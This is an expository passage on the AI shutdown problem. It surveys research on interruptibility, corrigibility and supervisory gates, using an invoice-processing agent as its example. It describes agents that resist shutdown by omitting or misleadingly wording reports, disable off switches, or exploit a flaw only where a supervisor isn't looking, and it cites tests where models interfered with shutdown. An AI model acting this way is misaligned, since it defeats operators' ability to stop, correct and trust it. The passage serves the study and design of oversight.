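A policy that never proposes *report* can continue with *work*, *begin* and *done* indefinitely. Each event is permitted, and a path to H always remains. A policy can only remove runs from the closed loop, but here it removes the runs in which the operator stops it. Even a policy that isn't hostile may skip reports because they take time, if training rewarded it for the number of invoices entered per hour.

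The usual plant model hides this problem because engineers normally let the stop request occur in every state, which is the cautious choice for safety. The model therefore contains a stop request after an unreported *mismatch*, although in reality nobody would make one. Even if the engineer allows *stop* only after *report*, the nonblocking check passes because the agent could still report.

The designer can require the report before any consequential action. After *mismatch*, the supervisor blocks *begin* until *report* has occurred. This requirement is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it whatever the agent's policy, provided the check for double payments sends its result to the gate as well as to the policy. An agent that does not report can then make no more payments.

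However, *report* is the same event whatever the message contains. Suppose the operator stops the agent after 90% of reports that plainly describe a double payment, but after only 1% of reports that call it a routine correction. The policy can then lower the chance of a stop from 90% to 1% by its choice of words. The string of events is *mismatch, report* in both cases, so no supervisor that decides from events alone can treat them differently. The gate could write the report from the bank's list of payments instead, but this works only for facts with an exact record, not for the agent's explanation of them.

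An engineer can also make the decision depend less on the agent's account. If there is a 5% chance each day that somebody compares the books with the bank's list, a double payment has about a 5% chance of going undiscovered for 60 days. Alternatively, the gate could force *halt* every evening unless the operator renews the agent's permission. An agent that reports nothing would then stop by default, although a false report might still persuade the operator to renew.

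### When obedience is not enough

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model this problem as a chain of causes. The agent makes an early choice, which may affect whether the human requests a shutdown. The agent then decides whether to obey, and the result affects the human's utility U, where zero is a neutral outcome. They define three conditions:

- **Obedience.** The agent shuts down with certainty if the human requests it, including in situations where the human would not normally do so.
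- **Vigilance.** The human requests a shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down.
- **Caution.** The expected utility of shutting down is at least zero.

If all three conditions hold, the expected utility of using the agent is at least zero. This follows because, whenever continuing looks worse than shutting down given what the human knows, a vigilant human requests a shutdown and the agent obeys. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as with an immediate shutdown, which has an expected utility of at least zero under the caution condition.

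A supervisor that can force a safe halt provides obedience, but the operator's vigilance depends on what the agent did earlier. Caution excludes an agent that makes itself indispensable, for instance by reorganising the accounts until nobody else can read them. Even a vigilant operator might have good reason not to stop such an agent.

Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. Their formal definition allows an exception, because vigilance depends on what the human knows. Suppose 10% of runs contain a double payment. Continuing has a utility of −5 in those runs and 1 in the others, and shutting down has a utility of 0. If the agent never reports double payments, the operator's expected utility from continuing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so a vigilant operator lets it continue. All three conditions hold, although honest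 reports would have raised the operator's expected utility to 0.9 by letting them stop only the runs with a double payment. If the utility of continuing with a double payment were −20 instead of −5, the expected utility from continuing would be −1.1, and a vigilant operator would have to stop the agent. But the operator can work this out only by knowing that the agent doesn't report double payments.

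An agent is non-obstructive under a change in the human's values and behavior if the human would still do at least as well as under a shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove (Theorem 14) that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. An agent that ignores shutdown can therefore leave its overseer worse off than a shutdown would under at least one such change.

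Suppose an agent might ignore a shutdown request in some situation, and a human who makes the request in that situation loses an amount α if the agent ignores it. With everything else fixed, a large enough α makes the human's expected utility arbitrarily low, which is why disobedience is dangerous. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, which happens to give the user the right outcome. If the user instead only wants the chatbot to obey, the expected utility is −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down.

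Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that satisfies all three conditions whenever a policy that satisfies them exists. But the algorithm requires the human's true utility function. A developer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it directly and would have much less need for a stop button.

### Learning from interruptions without learning to avoid them

An agent that learns from rewards may also change its behaviour because of earlier stops, as the warehouse robot did when it learned to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it learns in the long run.

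Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching state s′, each moves its estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

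The discount factor γ is the value of a reward received one step later, as a fraction of its value if received now. An interruption changes which action the agent takes next, so it changes Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, the discount factor γ is 1/2. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a second state where the reward is 1 per step. In the second state, an operator may interrupt the agent by forcing an action that gives no reward and returns it to the first state. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to move.

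Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by computing its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the agent takes under interruption. They prove that Q-learning and this modified Sarsa are safely interruptible in a finite environment where every state is reachable from every other, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

That last condition conflicts with reliable stopping. An operator who always interrupts the agent in some state would keep it from exploring there, so the proofs let the agent ignore some interruptions, with a probability that falls to zero over time. One schedule sets this probability to c/log t after t steps. With c = 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this, but a gate that always forces *halt* may break the condition.

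### What learners do when somebody overrides them

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. An agent crosses a warehouse through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped. It can instead take a longer route over a button that disables the interruption, and this earns the most reward on average. Leike and colleagues tried two learning agents of the time on a set of such safety tests. Neither solved them satisfactorily, which was expected because the reward didn't include the safety requirement.

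*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines which learning methods adapt to being overridden, where the executed action may differ from the one the agent chose, as happens behind a gate. In the main experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In the simulated task, the reward is 0 for honest work and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In the real task, these rewards are 2 and 3. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor blocks the exploit in the real task and aborts the task, and the agent receives a reward of −3.

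| Learning method | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in the real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploits | tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts |
| Sarsa with the agent's own next action | real | exploits | tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts |
| Sarsa with the executed next action | simulated | exploits | would try to exploit |
| Evolution strategies | real | works honestly | exploits successfully |

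Evolution strategies, which make small random changes to a whole policy and keep those that earn more reward, found the policy with the highest reward. That policy behaves well only where the supervisor looks. Each method gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the methods that earned less reward arguably preferable, because they make the flaw in the scoring obvious.

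Ignoring interventions can also lead an agent to ignore things that impair its actions. In another test, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. The two methods that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored any difference between chosen and executed actions. The two that avoided the whisky disabled the off switch.

These results don't transfer directly to language models. Developers commonly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy to increase reward. Leike and colleagues list policy gradient among the methods that are not safely interruptible without modification, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

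With several learners, making each one safely interruptible is not enough. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which leaves Adam afraid to brake even though he can still take full control of his car.

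El Mhamdi and colleagues require that every agent keeps exploring and that, given the current estimates, state and actions, updates to its estimates don't depend on how likely interruptions are. Q-learning agents can meet these requirements if they observe everybody's actions, but may fail if they see only their own, because they mistake the effects of another agent's interruption for the normal behaviour of the world. If the agents receive a signal at each interruption, they can exclude the affected experiences from their training data, which restores the guarantee. A gate could supply this signal from its log.

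### The shutdown theorems

An agent that has learned nothing from interruptions may still have a reason to influence the button if it plans ahead. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that choose as if they had beliefs and preferences. In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it, and these choices change only the probability of shutdown. In the bookkeeping example, a plain report leaves that probability at 90%, while a reassuring one lowers it to 1%.

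The First Theorem has six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account.
3. The agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
4. The agent doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
5. Its preferences are transitive.
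6. It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of the first.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers that the button stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. In the proof, when the agent prefers the button unpressed, preventing the press makes the better outcome more likely and the worse one less likely, and by condition 3 the attempt itself does not make either outcome worse for the agent.

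The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will often have such a preference. It assumes conditions 1 and 5 and completeness, meaning that for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Consider an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts within runs of the same length. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, at most 6 are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one run to the other.

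The Third Theorem drops the assumption that manipulation costs nothing. It keeps the conditions of the Second Theorem and adds that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when shutdown happens. The agent must also be patient enough to give up something early for a larger gain later, and to refuse an early gain that costs too much later. Let x be a run that continues, and let x′ be the same run cut short by a shutdown. By completeness, the agent finds one of them at least as good as the other:

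- If x is at least as good as x′, the agent strictly prefers to x′ a version of x with an early sacrifice and a larger later gain. It will therefore accept the early sacrifice to avoid the shutdown.
- If x′ is at least as good as x, the agent strictly prefers x′ to a version of x with an early gain and a larger later loss. It will therefore give up the early gain to bring about the shutdown.

For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today may give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering tomorrow's 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent a shutdown.

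Developers might try to break condition 3 by training the agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley doubts that this can provide much assurance. An agent could also use misleading arguments, promises or other agents, and training against each method separately may make it averse only to those particular methods. A gate has the same problem because it can block every listed method but not a misleading argument inside a permitted report.

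Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the First Theorem ignores what an agent learns from a request to stop. The request is evidence that continuing may be harmful, so an agent that gives human preferences some weight may then prefer to shut down. This is a good objection when the agent has received a request, but a reassuring report from the agent can keep the operator from making one.

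In recent tests, AI models have interfered with shutdown or monitoring. *ShutdownMod* (2026) shows how to turn recorded agent runs into further shutdown tests. Thorstad considers the evidence he reviews too weak to predict what agents would do when a catastrophe is at stake.

### Agents built not to interfere

One proposal gives up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Thorstad reports that when Cullen and colleagues (2026) did this in small grid environments, the agents learned to choose among the possible lengths almost at random while collecting nearly as many coins as possible within each length. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its run. But if a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an ordinary agent takes the long run, while an agent that picks between them at random averages 50.5 coins. Thorstad regards this as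 a serious drawback, because a longer run is often more useful.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that, in the off-switch game, an agent that is uncertain about its true objective can benefit from keeping its off switch, because a human's decision to use it is evidence that continuing would be bad. If the agent can get the same information elsewhere, however, it may prefer to disable the switch and then decide whether to continue.

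The strongest recent theorem is in Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi gives an agent five separate goals: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these goals, with larger weights on the earlier ones.

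With suitable weights, no gain on the later goals can make up for failing to wait. For instance, suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task reward lies between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from +1 to −1, which loses the agent 20 points. The agent could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding side effects and 2 for the task, or 19 in total, so it always waits. Similarly, a lie loses the agent 12 points and can gain it at most 7.

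This result is exact for a single round. If the agent has learned the five goals imperfectly, the limit on its probability of failure grows in proportion to the error. The theorem doesn't rule out the missing report, because the truthfulness score is +1 if every sentence the agent says is true, and an agent that sends no message therefore gets the full score. The agent still waits for approval, but the human may approve without knowing about the double payment.

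Nayebi also proves a version for several rounds, but its conditions implicitly restrict it to very impatient agents. The proof requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Aγ/(1 − γ), where A is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest reward. One margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, while A is more than four times that weight. So 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9, whatever weights the designer chooses. The agent must therefore value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The limit on failure also multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. With γ this small, that factor is more than 387 million over ten rounds. Thornley names impatience as one way to escape the Third Theorem, though it makes the agent less useful.

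### Constraining the agent or changing its incentives

A supervisor limits what any agent can do through the gate, while work on incentives aims at agents that don't try to interfere. Another of Nayebi's results is that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules of corrigibility. Given any computer program, one can construct an agent that breaks a rule if and only if the program finishes, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes. The supervisor has an advantage here because a gate that can refuse the forbidden action works whether or not the program finishes.

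Proofs about incentives assume a particular kind of agent, either a learner that keeps a table of estimates or an agent that maximises a known sum of goals, and nobody has shown that a large language model is either. But incentives also affect actions that a gate cannot check. A gate can ensure only that the agent sends a report, but an agent with no reason to prefer continuing also has no reason to word that report misleadingly.

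Each approach also affects how well the other works. An agent with a reason to avoid being stopped will look for events that the engineer left out of the plant model, so better incentives make gaps in the model less dangerous. Training behind a gate can in turn create bad incentives, as it did for the evolution strategies that behaved well only in simulation. A developer can reduce this risk by training with a method that ignores the gate's interventions. The agent will then keep proposing forbidden actions, but the operator can see what it is trying to do from the gate's log of refusals.
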